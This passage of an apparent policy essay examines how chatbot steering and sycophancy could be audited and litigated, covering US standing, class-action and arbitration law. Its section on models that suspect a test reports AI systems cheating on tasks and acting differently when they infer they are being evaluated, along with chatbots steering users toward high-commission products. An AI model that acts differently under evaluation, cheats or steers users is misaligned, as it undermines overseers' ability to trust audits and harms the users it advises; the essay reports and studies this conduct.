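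If 1,000 people each contributed ten shopping conversations, the group could measure the chatbot's rate to within about 1 percentage point, which is precise enough to find the 55%. But the group still wouldn't know what the rate should have been, and the company could reply that the kettle is slightly better.

An auditor can get closer to an answer by running controlled comparisons, but has to guess what real users ask. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested how much this matters. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check an outsider's method against the company's private data. They had five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer to each of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Another model then checked the answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour.

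The estimates were typically within a factor of three or four of the rates in real use, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. An auditor with 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of something that happens once in about 33,000 conversations. Companies usually hide their models' private reasoning from outsiders, but hiding it from the grader made the estimates only slightly worse on average. The method did much worse on misbehaviour connected with longer tasks, in which the model uses tools, because WildChat has few such conversations.

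That is encouraging for finding rare, conspicuous faults. But the 19 categories, which include emotional reliance and fabricated facts, do not include favoring a sponsor's products. To find the bias in the kettle recommendations, an auditor would have to suspect it and count them.

Only the company that runs a chatbot can test an unreleased model on its users' real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with its current model, removes the last answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. The researchers applied this method to four releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. Its worst error for the newest model was on the use of web search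 as a calculator, for which it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real figure was 35.2.

The same procedure could show how often each of two versions of a shopping chatbot recommends the high-commission kettle to the same customers. If only one version is biased towards that kettle, the other version's answers approximate what each customer would have been told without the bias. A court could order a company to give plaintiffs access to the logs, but the logs may be incomplete. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study changes over a year.

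A company can also have the data and fail to measure the right thing. OpenAI had more information about GPT-4o than anyone else but didn't measure sycophancy before release. Some harm is hard to find even when a company looks for it. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and a classifier that reads one answer at a time would miss them.

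### When the model suspects a test

An audit is informative only if the chatbot behaves the same way with the auditor as with its users. Recent models often infer that they may be in a test, and some change their behaviour as a result. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

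Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, treated a situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

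peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, as it came from a couple of days' work on a single artificial task.

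Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they thought someone was watching. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and the effect went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

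In these experiments, models carried out tasks rather than flattering people or selling them things, so the results don't show how a shopping chatbot would treat an auditor. But they do weaken audits as evidence either way. An audit might find no manipulation only because the chatbot recognized the test. And if an audit did find manipulation, the company could reply that its chatbot behaves better with real customers, as Hsu and Arnesen's models did.

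Basing tests on real conversations avoids much of the problem. In the simulations by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, models suspected a test about as often as they did in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. An outside auditor could do something similar by asking ordinary questions from ordinary accounts. This should be fairly easy for customer questions about kettles, which are short and need no background. Imitating someone who has been confiding in a chatbot for a year is much harder.

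## What courts require: injury, common proof and the right to sue together

Suppose an auditor has found that the chatbot leans toward high-commission kettles, and one buyer has sued the company in federal court on behalf of all 100 million users. The auditor can estimate an average loss of $2 per user, but a court that awards damages wants to know which users lost money and how much. The average could mean that 90 million users lost nothing, because they would have bought the same kettle anyway, while the other 10 million lost $20 each. Most of the legal difficulties arise because nobody knows which users belong to which group.

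### A concrete injury

The buyer first has to show standing. The leading case is *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 2021. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put alerts in 8,185 people's files labelling them as potential terrorists or other suspects because their names resembled names on a government list. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses.

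The U.S. Supreme Court requires a harm with a "close relationship" to one that courts have traditionally recognized. Telling a business that a customer may be a terrorist is close to defamation, so the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any business during the period in question, and the Court ruled that they had no concrete injury. All 8,185 also complained about the format of TransUnion's letters to them. That claim failed for everyone except Ramirez, the named plaintiff, because the others had not shown that the format harmed them.

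Losing money is a traditional injury, and even $2 is enough. The 10 million users who lost $20 would therefore have standing, but the other 90 million would not, even though the chatbot treated both groups the same way. The Court did not decide in TransUnion whether a judge may certify a class before removing its uninjured members, and in 2025 it dismissed another case that raised the question.

It is less clear whether steering without a measurable loss would count as an injury. The ruling on the letters suggests that receiving a defective message isn't an injury unless the message changed something. A plaintiff would need an older legal wrong that resembles the steering. One candidate is taking a secret commission, which an agent must hand over even if the client lost nothing. This fits the kettle example well if the court accepts that the company was the buyer's agent. It doesn't fit sycophancy,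 because nobody took a commission.

A plaintiff who only wants the company to remove the chatbot's bias may have an easier time than one who seeks damages. The Impact Fund's *SCOTUS Rules on TransUnion v. Ramirez Class Action* explains that a likely future harm might support a request for a court order, but not a request for damages. Someone who still shops with the chatbot could argue that they are likely to be harmed again.

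Justice Thomas dissented in TransUnion, arguing from history that the violation of a private right is enough for a lawsuit, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization. The federal limits on standing don't bind state courts, and some take a similar view. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people could sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any harm beyond the violation of their rights. California's unfair competition law, however, requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

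This difference between courts can put a company in an awkward position. It can usually move a large class action from state court to federal court, but if it then persuades the federal judge that the plaintiffs lack standing, the judge has to send the case back to state court.

### Statistics as common proof

The buyer next has to show that one trial can settle the important questions for everyone in the class. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), about 1.5 million women accused the retailer of discriminating against them in pay and promotion. Local managers had made most of these decisions at their own discretion. The Supreme Court refused to certify the class because it saw no convincing proof of a company-wide policy that linked the decisions.

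A chatbot case looks stronger on this point. One model with one set of hidden instructions is more like a single manager who deals with every employee. Whether it favored high-commission kettles has one answer. The company would have a better reply if the model had learned to treat gullible users differently, as the model trained by Williams, Carroll and colleagues did. The conversations would then differ too much to serve as common proof, so the plaintiffs would have to argue about the company's earlier conduct, such as its decision to train on users' ratings.

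Even if the lean raised a common question, the court would still need to know who lost money. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (Salib, 2022) describes how the women in Dukes proposed to handle a similar problem. The court would individually decide the claims of a random sample of the women, then award everyone in the class the sample's average recovery, reduced by the share of sampled claims that failed.

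In the kettle example, a court might examine 1,000 users and find that 100 of them had lost $20. It would then award $2 to each of the 100 million users, and the company would pay $200 million, which is the correct total. But 90 million people would be paid for a loss they never had, and the other 10 million would get a tenth of what they lost. The Supreme Court called this kind of plan "Trial by Formula" and rejected it.

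Five years later, in Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo, the Court accepted an average as evidence. Workers at a pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Their expert timed a sample of workers on video and estimated about 18 minutes a day in some departments and 21 in another. The Court allowed this because each worker could have used the same average in an individual suit, since the workers did similar jobs and Tyson had failed to record their time. Salib notes that scholars disagree about whether this decision revived statistical proof more generally.

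A kettle buyer would probably fail that test. A plaintiff in an ordinary civil case has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and the average implies only a 10% chance that any given user lost money.

Limiting the class to people who bought what the chatbot promoted would help. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 40.7%. If the steering drove nobody away from sponsored books, it accounts for about a third of the sponsored choices in that group, still less than half. On the same assumption, steering accounts for about 56% of the sponsored choices in the group whose chatbot was not told to hide its persuasion.

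In that last case, each buyer could argue that the chatbot had more likely than not changed their choice. Some courts reason this way about toxic chemicals, inferring that a chemical caused a person's illness if exposure more than doubles the risk. Under this test, statistics would be least useful against the weaker, hidden steering.

Chatbot companies may have better records than Tyson did. Replaying the logged conversations with an unbiased version of the chatbot would show what it would have told each user, but not what each user would have bought.

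Salib proposes to address this gap with machine learning. A jury would decide the claims of a sample of class members, and an algorithm would learn from those verdicts to predict what the jury would decide for everyone else. In a weaker version, either side could challenge any of the predictions. Salib argues that the Supreme Court's real objection to Trial by Formula was its inaccuracy for individual class members, which such an algorithm could reduce. The method might work for kettles if people's shopping histories show how much they care about price. But if the evidence doesn't show what a particular user would have bought, neither the jury nor an algorithm trained on its verdicts can determine it.

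### The "light" cigarette case

The closest precedent for a slight deception of millions of people is the Second Circuit's *McLaughlin v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2008), better known as *McLaughlin v. American Tobacco*. Smokers sought $800 billion, alleging that cigarette makers had used the word "light" to suggest a healthier product. Machines measured less tar and nicotine in light cigarettes, but most people who smoked them took in as much as they would have from regular ones, because they inhaled more deeply or smoked more. *Tobacco Industry Wins 2nd Circuit Reversal of Certification and Ultimate Dismissal* (2009), by the defence-side law firm Jones Day, puts the class at 50 million people.

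The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, certified the class in a 540-page opinion, according to FindLaw's *Are Courts the Right Place to Address Large-Scale Corporate Wrongdoing?* Three appeals judges unanimously reversed the decision.

The smokers had sued under a federal racketeering law that required each of them to have relied on the deception. The appeals court assumed that the companies had given everyone the same misleading impression, but held that this didn't prove reliance, because some people might have bought light cigarettes for the taste or because they seemed cool. The smokers' expert estimated that 90.1% had chosen light cigarettes for their supposed health benefits. But the expert had in effect asked whether people prefer a safer cigarette to a more dangerous one, other things being equal, and nobody who understood that question would choose the dangerous one.

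The smokers also borrowed an argument from securities law. When a company lies to investors, courts can presume that the lie affected the share price and that everyone who bought at that price therefore relied on the lie. The appeals court replied that the market for consumer goods is much less efficient than the stock market. A National Cancer Institute report in 2001 found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had substantially reduced disease, yet neither sales nor prices of light cigarettes changed much afterwards. Three of the six named plaintiffs kept buying them after suing.

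Smokers' losses also differed. Light and regular cigarettes had always cost the same, so a smoker who would otherwise have bought regular ones lost no money. Someone who would have quit could claim the whole cost of the cigarettes, and someone who would have smoked less could claim part of it.

Weinstein had planned to get around these differences by having a jury set a lump sum for the whole class. Experts would estimate what fraction of smokers had been deceived and how much they had lost on average, and the companies would pay the total into a fund. Smokers would then claim their shares, and anything left over would be used to benefit the class.

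The Second Circuit rejected this plan for two reasons. First, the total might have little to do with the harm the companies had caused, and Weinstein himself had called the evidence on the share of smokers deceived "quite weak". Claim forms could keep undeserving smokers from collecting, but the companies would not get the leftover money back, so they could still pay too much. Second, the plan would have taken away the companies' right to contest individual claims.

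The kettle buyers have some advantages over the smokers. A smoker may never have seen or considered a health claim, whereas a kettle buyer asked for advice, and the transcript shows the answer. Replaying conversations could also give a much better estimate of the total loss than the tobacco experts had. The secrecy would help too, because it would make it harder for the company to argue, as the tobacco companies could, that many plaintiffs had known the truth for years and sued too late. But the company could still argue that a given buyer chose the kettle for its color, and the court's second reason for refusing a lump sum would apply however accurate the total was.

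The Second Circuit also considered holding a separate trial on the tobacco companies' scheme, as Judge Posner had suggested in the tax-loan case. It declined because reliance, injury and damages would remain to be decided. So the two appeals courts disagreed about how useful it is to decide only part of a case. A partial decision might be useless to the kettle buyers, who each lost $20, unless the company then settled, since few of them would go to a hearing to prove the rest of their claims.

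In a separate suit by the federal government under the same racketeering law, a trial court did find "overwhelming evidence" that the cigarette makers had intentionally used misleading descriptions. The government did not have to prove that any particular smoker had relied on those descriptions.

### When everyone overpaid

California's rule on reliance is easier for plaintiffs. In re Tobacco II, which the state's supreme court decided in 2009, also concerned deceptive cigarette marketing. The court held that under the state's unfair competition law, only the named plaintiffs have to show that they relied on the deception and lost money as a result. They don't have to identify the exact advertisements that misled them if the campaign was long and widespread. A single kettle buyer who can show reliance and loss could therefore represent many others. Later decisions have limited this rule,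 and a class generally can't include people who never encountered the misleading statement. In federal court, class members who want damages also have to satisfy TransUnion.

The price-premium theory goes further and treats everyone who bought the product as having lost money. If a false label lets a seller charge $5 more, every buyer overpays by $5, including those who never read the label. Nobody has to ask why each person bought the product. Economists can estimate the premium by comparing the prices of similar products, or by asking survey respondents to choose between versions with different features and prices.

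The smokers in McLaughlin tried two versions of this theory. In the first, an expert used a survey to estimate that light cigarettes were worth 77.7% less than they would have been if the health claim were true. The court called this speculation because it required people to price a healthy cigarette, which has never existed. It also ruled that the racketeering law doesn't compensate buyers for a disappointed expectation, though that objection does not necessarily apply under state consumer law. The second version tried to estimate how far prices would have fallen if the truth had come out. It failed largely because light cigarettes cost the same as regular ones and their price hadn't dropped after 2001.

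The theory could work for a chatbot subscription. Suppose a company charges $20 a month and advertises impartial advice, and people would pay only $19 if they knew about the lean. Every subscriber has then overpaid by $1 a month, even those who never asked about kettles. The wrong is the advertisement, which was the same for everyone, so the court wouldn't have to examine the conversations.

A suit against Anthropic takes this form, though it concerns how much usage customers received. Konnath (2026), in *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*, reports a complaint that two expensive plans, advertised as offering five and twenty times the usage of a cheaper one, gave customers far less. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge narrowed the case but let it proceed because the advertising was "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight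 Over Claude Usage Rates*. Usage is much easier to measure than impartiality, and plaintiffs can compare it with a number in the advertisement. A vague promise of a "helpful" assistant would be much harder to test.

The overpayment theory fails for people who use a chatbot for free, because someone who paid nothing can't have overpaid. Lawyers could argue that these users gave their data or attention in exchange for the service, but they would have to put a price on either. They could also argue that the commissions had raised the price of the favored kettles, but that would spread the loss over everyone who bought one, including people who had never used the chatbot. Neither argument helps a free user who got flattery instead of an honest opinion of a business plan.

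Statutory damages would solve the problem of pricing the harm. *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a privacy suit filed against OpenAI in May 2026 in which each violation could cost $5,000. One million violations would come to $5 billion. But the $5,000 figure comes from California's wiretapping and recording laws. A suit over manipulation would need a statute that sets damages for manipulation, and in federal court each class member would still have to show a concrete injury.

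### Whether users gave up the right to sue together

A company with a valid class waiver may never have to argue about these requirements. Soon after a buyer sues, the company can ask the judge to send the claim to arbitration, where a private arbitrator hears only that buyer's case.

The Supreme Court strengthened such waivers in AT&T v. Concepcion (2011). AT&T had advertised phones as free but charged the Concepcions $30.22 in sales tax on theirs. California's courts had generally refused to enforce class waivers in standard consumer contracts when many customers had small claims. The Court held, five to four, that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. Justice Breyer's dissent quoted Posner's remark about the sort of person who sues for $30.

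California has kept one exception. Its supreme court held in 2017 that a contract can't take away a person's right to seek an order that protects the general public. A kettle buyer might therefore be able to seek an order to end the lean without bringing a class action, although the order wouldn't repay anyone.

A waiver binds only people who agreed to it, and courts have recently looked closely at how chatbot companies obtain that agreement. Courts are generally more willing to enforce terms when users have to tick a box than when the page merely links to them. ChatGPT's terms include an arbitration clause and a class waiver, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the notice is at the bottom of the home page, where people can type and send a message without reading it. The firm compares this to having no real notice and considers it uncertain whether a court would enforce the terms.

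xAI has already lost on this point. In *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, Goldman, a law professor, discusses a ruling of August 2026 that the terms of its chatbot Grok did not bind a user who had signed up for an account. The notice was in small gray and white type at the bottom of a black screen, below a line for people who already had accounts. The judge reasoned that a new user would stop reading at that line. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that in October a second judge adopted this reasoning and refused to send a subscriber's proposed class action to arbitration.

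These victories may not last. Goldman says the screen would be trivially easy to fix, for example by putting the notice above the sign-up buttons. The gaming company Roblox won a similar dispute because its notice was clearly displayed directly below the button, according to the National Law Review. A badly written clause can still fail even if the user ticked a box. Goldman also describes an August 2026 appeals court ruling that a rent-payment website operator's promise to arbitrate was illusory because the operator could change its terms at any time without telling anyone.

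Companies also ask different things of users. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), people agree to the terms by accessing the company's services, but if a court followed the Grok rulings, much would depend on what a user saw when signing up. The suit over Claude's usage limits is going ahead in court.

If an arbitration clause looks enforceable, the threat of using it may be enough to end a case. After a data breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, customers sued both companies. OpenAI asked the court to order individual arbitration, and the plaintiffs dropped their claims before responding, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. They may have had other reasons, since Mixpanel had also asked the court to dismiss the case.

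### Suing a company that isn't in the contract

Plaintiffs can try to avoid a waiver by suing a company other than the one whose terms contain it. ChatGPT subscribers did this when they sued Microsoft, alleging that it had forced OpenAI to rely on its cloud computing and so raised the price of subscriptions. Microsoft argued that the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms should protect it too. TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'* reports that at a hearing in April 2026, Judge Pitts wondered why he should have to consider the subscribers' agreement with OpenAI at all. In September, Microsoft failed to force the claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. But the judge dismissed the subscribers' antitrust claim.

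The argument that failed for Microsoft has succeeded for other companies. Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Allows Software Vendor to Enforce Website Operators Arbitration Agreement* (2025) describes how Twilio, a software supplier, relied on the terms of an online retailer that used its product. In the Northern District of California's *L.W.A. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025), LinkedIn did the same with the terms of Noom, a website that had installed its tracking tool. Under California law, an outsider to a contract can use its arbitration clause if the plaintiff's claim relies on the contract or is closely intertwined with it, according to another ruling from the same court.

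The kettle buyer could therefore sue the manufacturer that paid the commission, or the developer whose model the shopping chatbot runs on. A claim that the manufacturer secretly paid for recommendations might not depend on the chatbot's terms, which would make it much harder to send to arbitration than a claim that the chatbot failed to give the impartial advice its terms promised.

### Thousands of arbitrations at once

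Some lawyers have responded to class waivers with mass arbitration, filing thousands of individual claims at once. Arbitration clauses often make the company pay most of the fees. If the company's share were $1,000 per case, 5,000 kettle buyers with claims of $20 each could leave it with a $5 million bill over claims worth $100,000 in total. The company would have a strong reason to settle even if it expected to win every case.

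The Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports in *Private Power Public Harm* (2025) that some companies have responded to mass arbitration by rewriting their clauses, refusing to pay the fees or making claims against the plaintiffs' lawyers. Arbitration providers have begun to change their rules and fees. The institute welcomes these changes as protection against abuse, but they also make it harder to pursue valid small claims. OpenAI's terms include special provisions for mass arbitration and require users to contact the company before taking legal action.

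Mass arbitration also works poorly for harm that people haven't noticed, because lawyers have to find and sign up each client. If they recruited 50,000 kettle buyers who had each lost $20, their claims would cover $1 million of the $200 million loss.

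## Proving harm to a group when no member can prove it

A court could find that a chatbot had cost its users $200 million and still award them nothing, because no user could show that they were among those who lost money. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) that AI will often cause this kind of harm. He argues that lawmakers could respond by writing laws that let courts measure the harm and assign damages for the group as a whole.

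### One model, many conversations

When one model replaces many human decision-makers, the claims against it become more alike. Landlords used to set rents separately, sometimes after phoning competitors to ask what they charged. Many then adopted RealPage's pricing software, and people who accuse them of colluding through it can point to a single program. The landlords reply that the software only recommended rents, which each of them could reject. A chatbot company could similarly argue that even if its model steered every user the same way, each user decided whether to buy.

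Chatbots can also make claims less alike. A brokerage that used to show every customer the same web page can now have a different conversation with each one. Developers add some randomness to a model's answers, so two customers with the same savings and the same question may get different advice. If the case depends on what the chatbot told each customer, the judge may have to consider the conversations one by one. Wilf-Townsend warns against exaggerating this problem. Human brokers don't say the same thing to everyone either, so a chatbot makes certification harder only where it replaces something more uniform, such as a web page.

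Lawsuits therefore have a better chance when they target what a company does once for all users, such as training or marketing a model. In the copyright suits against AI developers, for example, a search of the training data can establish whose books a developer copied, if the developer kept good records. But whether the model later produced a passage too close to one of those books depends on the passage, and perhaps on how hard a user tried to extract it.

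In the kettle example, the upstream conduct could be the decision to let commissions affect the ranking, or a promise of impartial advice. For flattery, it could be the decision to train on thumbs-up ratings without testing for sycophancy, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update. But the same training decision can affect users differently, so plaintiffs might prove that the company was careless with everyone and still be unable to identify whom it harmed.

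### The self-dealing chatbot

Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage that has a legal duty to act in its customers' interests but whose chatbot favors the products that earn the firm the most. The evidence shows that an acceptable chatbot would have recommended these products to 4,000 customers, but this one recommended them to 5,000. It therefore steered 1,000 customers, but nobody can tell which of the 5,000 they were.

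He calls this a probabilistic wrong, one that shows up in a group's statistics but that no member can prove individually. Rerunning the conversations on an honest model may not identify the 1,000, because two honest models can produce the same total but different results for a particular customer. Even a single model may give different answers to the same question.

With that much randomness, there may be no specific group of steered customers to identify. Suppose the firm has 10,000 customers in identical circumstances. An honest chatbot would have had a 40% chance of recommending the more expensive product to each of them, and the firm's chatbot had a 50% chance. The firm worsened everyone's odds by the same amount. No record could identify the roughly 1,000 customers it steered, because chance would have decided which customers an honest chatbot sent to the more expensive product.

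Each of the 5,000 has only a 20% chance of having been steered, so under the ordinary more-likely-than-not rule they would all lose and the firm would pay nothing. Rosenberg (1984), in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, identified the same problem in litigation over asbestos and the drug DES. He argued that the rule often made causation impossible to prove, which defeated the law's aims of deterring and compensating harm. He proposed making defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they had caused the harm.

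Wilf-Townsend applies this idea to the chatbot. If each of the 1,000 steered customers lost $500, the total loss is $500,000. Divided among 5,000 people, that is $100 each, or 20% of what one steered customer lost.

| Rule | The firm pays | Each of the 1,000 steered customers gets | Each of the other 4,000 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Presume that the chatbot steered all 5,000 | $2.5 million | $500 | $500 |
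| Proportional damages | $500,000 | $100 | $100 |

Only proportional damages make the firm pay for exactly the harm it caused. Under the ordinary rule, it could steer up to 4,000 customers without owing any damages. Steering one more would raise the probability above half, and the firm would owe full damages to all 8,001 people who had received the recommendation. A firm that understood this would steer no more than 4,000. Economists have argued for each kind of rule, and *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) surveys both.

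### Paying people who lost nothing

One objection to proportional damages is that four-fifths of the money goes to customers who would have bought the more expensive product anyway, while those who lost $500 get only $100. Wilf-Townsend accepts both points, but thinks this may still be better than compensating nobody or making the firm pay five times what its customers lost. A court could avoid the windfalls by giving the money to a related charity. That would deter the firm just as well, but the customers it had steered would get nothing.

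In *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, Rosenberg (1996) defends collective treatment by arguing that people choosing in advance would want their claims decided together, with no right to opt out. The brokerage example suggests why. A customer who has just received the recommendation has a one-in-five chance of having lost $500. Proportional damages would pay the expected loss of $100, while an individual suit would cost a great deal and pay nothing. Rosenberg considers deterrence the strongest justification for collective treatment.

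This argument is less comforting to someone who lost their life savings and gets back only a fifth. Diffuse manipulation is an easier case because the losses are small. A kettle buyer who lost $20 would get $2 back, which is unfair but wouldn't ruin them.

More detailed evidence could reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that in repeated runs of one customer's conversation, the firm's chatbot recommends the more expensive product 30% of the time and an unbiased model does so 10% of the time. If the firm's bias never shifts a recommendation toward the cheaper product, the probability that it caused this customer to be recommended the expensive one is (30 − 10) ÷ 30, or two-thirds, which would be enough to win under the ordinary rule. For a customer with rates of 85% and 80%, the probability is only about 6%. A court could scale each customer's payment to this probability. That would partly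 provide the accuracy for individual class members that, in Salib's view, the Supreme Court really wanted when it rejected averaged awards in Dukes.

Courts have been reluctant to adopt proportional damages in mass-injury cases. Salib notes that the Supreme Court held that the plan in Dukes violated due process and the Rules Enabling Act as well as the class action rule. The Act prevents procedural rules from changing people's substantive rights, so a judge can't use a class action to give people damages they couldn't win individually. But a legislature could create a right to proportional damages. The class action would then enforce an existing right, and the company would have less reason to complain that it couldn't contest who was steered.

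Gifford (2006) raises a broader concern about who would be liable, and to whom. Courts used to settle both questions by requiring proof that a defendant's wrongful conduct injured a particular person. Workers' compensation laws replaced that requirement with statutory limits. Gifford argues that courts later allowed people to recover without proof of individual causation but didn't adopt such limits. Liability for chatbots could also lack limits, since almost any system that makes recommendations will lean slightly in some direction. A statute could set a minimum size for an unlawful lean, or apply only to companies that owe their customers a duty of loyalty, as the brokerage does.

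Even then, the damages would depend heavily on the estimate of what an honest chatbot would have done. If the court decided that the right number was 4,200 customers instead of 4,000, a difference of 5%, the number steered would fall from 1,000 to 800 and the damages would fall by 20%. At 3,800, the number steered would rise to 1,200 and the damages would rise by 20%.

### How many conversations it takes

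Suppose an honest chatbot recommends the dearer product in 10% of conversations and the company's chatbot does so in 11%. To detect the difference, an investigator needs a sample of conversations from each. The usual approximation for the size of each sample is:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z₂* to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first term is then about 7.849. The term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.0979, or 0.1879, and the squared difference is 0.0001. The result is about 14,700 conversations in each group.

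| Honest chatbot's rate | Company's chatbot's rate | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 385 |
| 10% | 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 57,800 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.4 million |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it. Telling a rate of 55% from a fair rate of 50% takes 780 answers if the fair rate is already known. If the fair rate also has to be measured, it takes about 1,560 answers from each chatbot.

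These figures assume that the conversations are independent. Ten conversations with one person are less informative than ten with different people, since someone who likes expensive kettles probably likes expensive toasters too. If each user contributes ten conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the 14,700 rises to about 28,000. An investigator who checks 100 types of product should also expect about five false alarms even if the chatbot is honest. A threshold that corrects for 100 tests would require about 35,000 conversations in each group for every type of product.

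Calculating damages takes far more data than detecting a lean. If two samples of 14,700 conversations each showed a difference of exactly 1 percentage point, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 1.7 points, so the highest estimate of damages would be more than five times the lowest. Reducing the margin of error to a tenth of a point would take about 720,000 conversations in each group. An outsider would struggle to invent that many realistic questions, but a large company's logs could easily contain that many conversations.

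Plaintiffs usually have to get past a motion to dismiss before they can see those logs. In Newman v. Google, Black video creators and others alleged that YouTube's algorithm discriminated by race. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2023, after the plaintiffs had tried six times to state a claim. The judge thought it plausible that such an algorithm could discriminate, but saw little in the complaint to suggest that it had discriminated against these plaintiffs. An audit of 14,700 conversations could make a lean plausible, but the named plaintiff would still need some reason to think it had affected them.

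### Finding an honest chatbot for comparison

The brokerage example is based on the assumption that an acceptable chatbot would have sent 4,000 customers to the more expensive product. In a real case, the two sides would probably dispute that number more than any other.

The plaintiffs could use an earlier version of the same chatbot as the baseline. But companies often change several things at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and prices, products and customers change too. If a shopping chatbot recommends more expensive kettles in December than it did in October, the cause might be the new version or Christmas. And if the bias had grown gradually, the earlier version would already have some of it, so the comparison would underestimate the harm.

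An A/B test avoids the Christmas problem because both versions are in use at the same time. Unlike a rerun of old conversations, it can also record what people bought. But it measures only the difference between versions, so if both favor high-commission kettles equally, the test will show no difference and the company may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong. The test may also be too small. With 5,000 conversations in each group, it would have only a 37% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%.

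Rerunning the logged conversations on a neutral model holds the customers and their questions constant. Wilf-Townsend points out that once a court accepts a comparison model as reliable, it can apply the model to the whole class without hiring an expert for each member. The difficulty is choosing the model. If the bias comes from a hidden instruction about commissions, the experts can delete the instruction and rerun the same chatbot. If it comes from training, they would have to retrain the model or use a different one, which would also differ from the original in other ways.

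Reruns can also carry over the bias they are meant to remove. Suppose the company's chatbot criticizes the cheaper kettle in five messages before the customer asks which one to buy. A neutral model that reads those messages and writes only the final answer may well recommend the more expensive kettle. The comparison would then suggest that the company had done nothing wrong. Starting again from the customer's first message avoids this, but after one or two different replies the real customer might have said something else, and someone would have to guess what.

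### Liability without proof of loss

A legislature could avoid most of these calculations by making a company liable for what it did to each person, whatever happened next. In Baker v. CVS, a job applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain had used AI to assess applicants' honesty in video interviews. Massachusetts bans employers from making applicants take lie detector tests. If the software counts as a lie detector, the court doesn't have to ask whether it misjudged anyone or kept anyone from being hired. Suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law work similarly.

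Federal courts would still require a concrete injury. The judge in Baker accepted that an applicant who hadn't received a legally required notice had suffered one, but suggested that someone who had never taken the test might not have.

These laws often set statutory damages, a fixed sum owed for each violation without proof of the amount of loss. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses this approach for companion chatbots. It allows a person to obtain actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, as well as attorney's fees and a court order. Plaintiffs don't have to prove how much they lost, but because the law requires "injury in fact as a result of a violation", they must still prove that the violation injured them.

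SB 243 also barely addresses manipulation. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Bots used only for customer service are exempt, so the law probably wouldn't cover a retailer's chatbot that recommends kettles. Covered companies must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and warn that the product may not suit some minors. None of these duties would stop a chatbot from flattering an adult or favoring a sponsor.

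Nevertheless, the potential damages are large. Suppose a company with 5 million users in California leaves out the warning about minors. It would owe at least $5 billion if every user could show an injury, or $50 million if only 1% could. The law doesn't define a violation, so plaintiffs might argue that every session without the warning counts as one. At 100 sessions per user, those totals would rise to $500 billion and $5 billion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law drew attention because it could produce significant damage claims.

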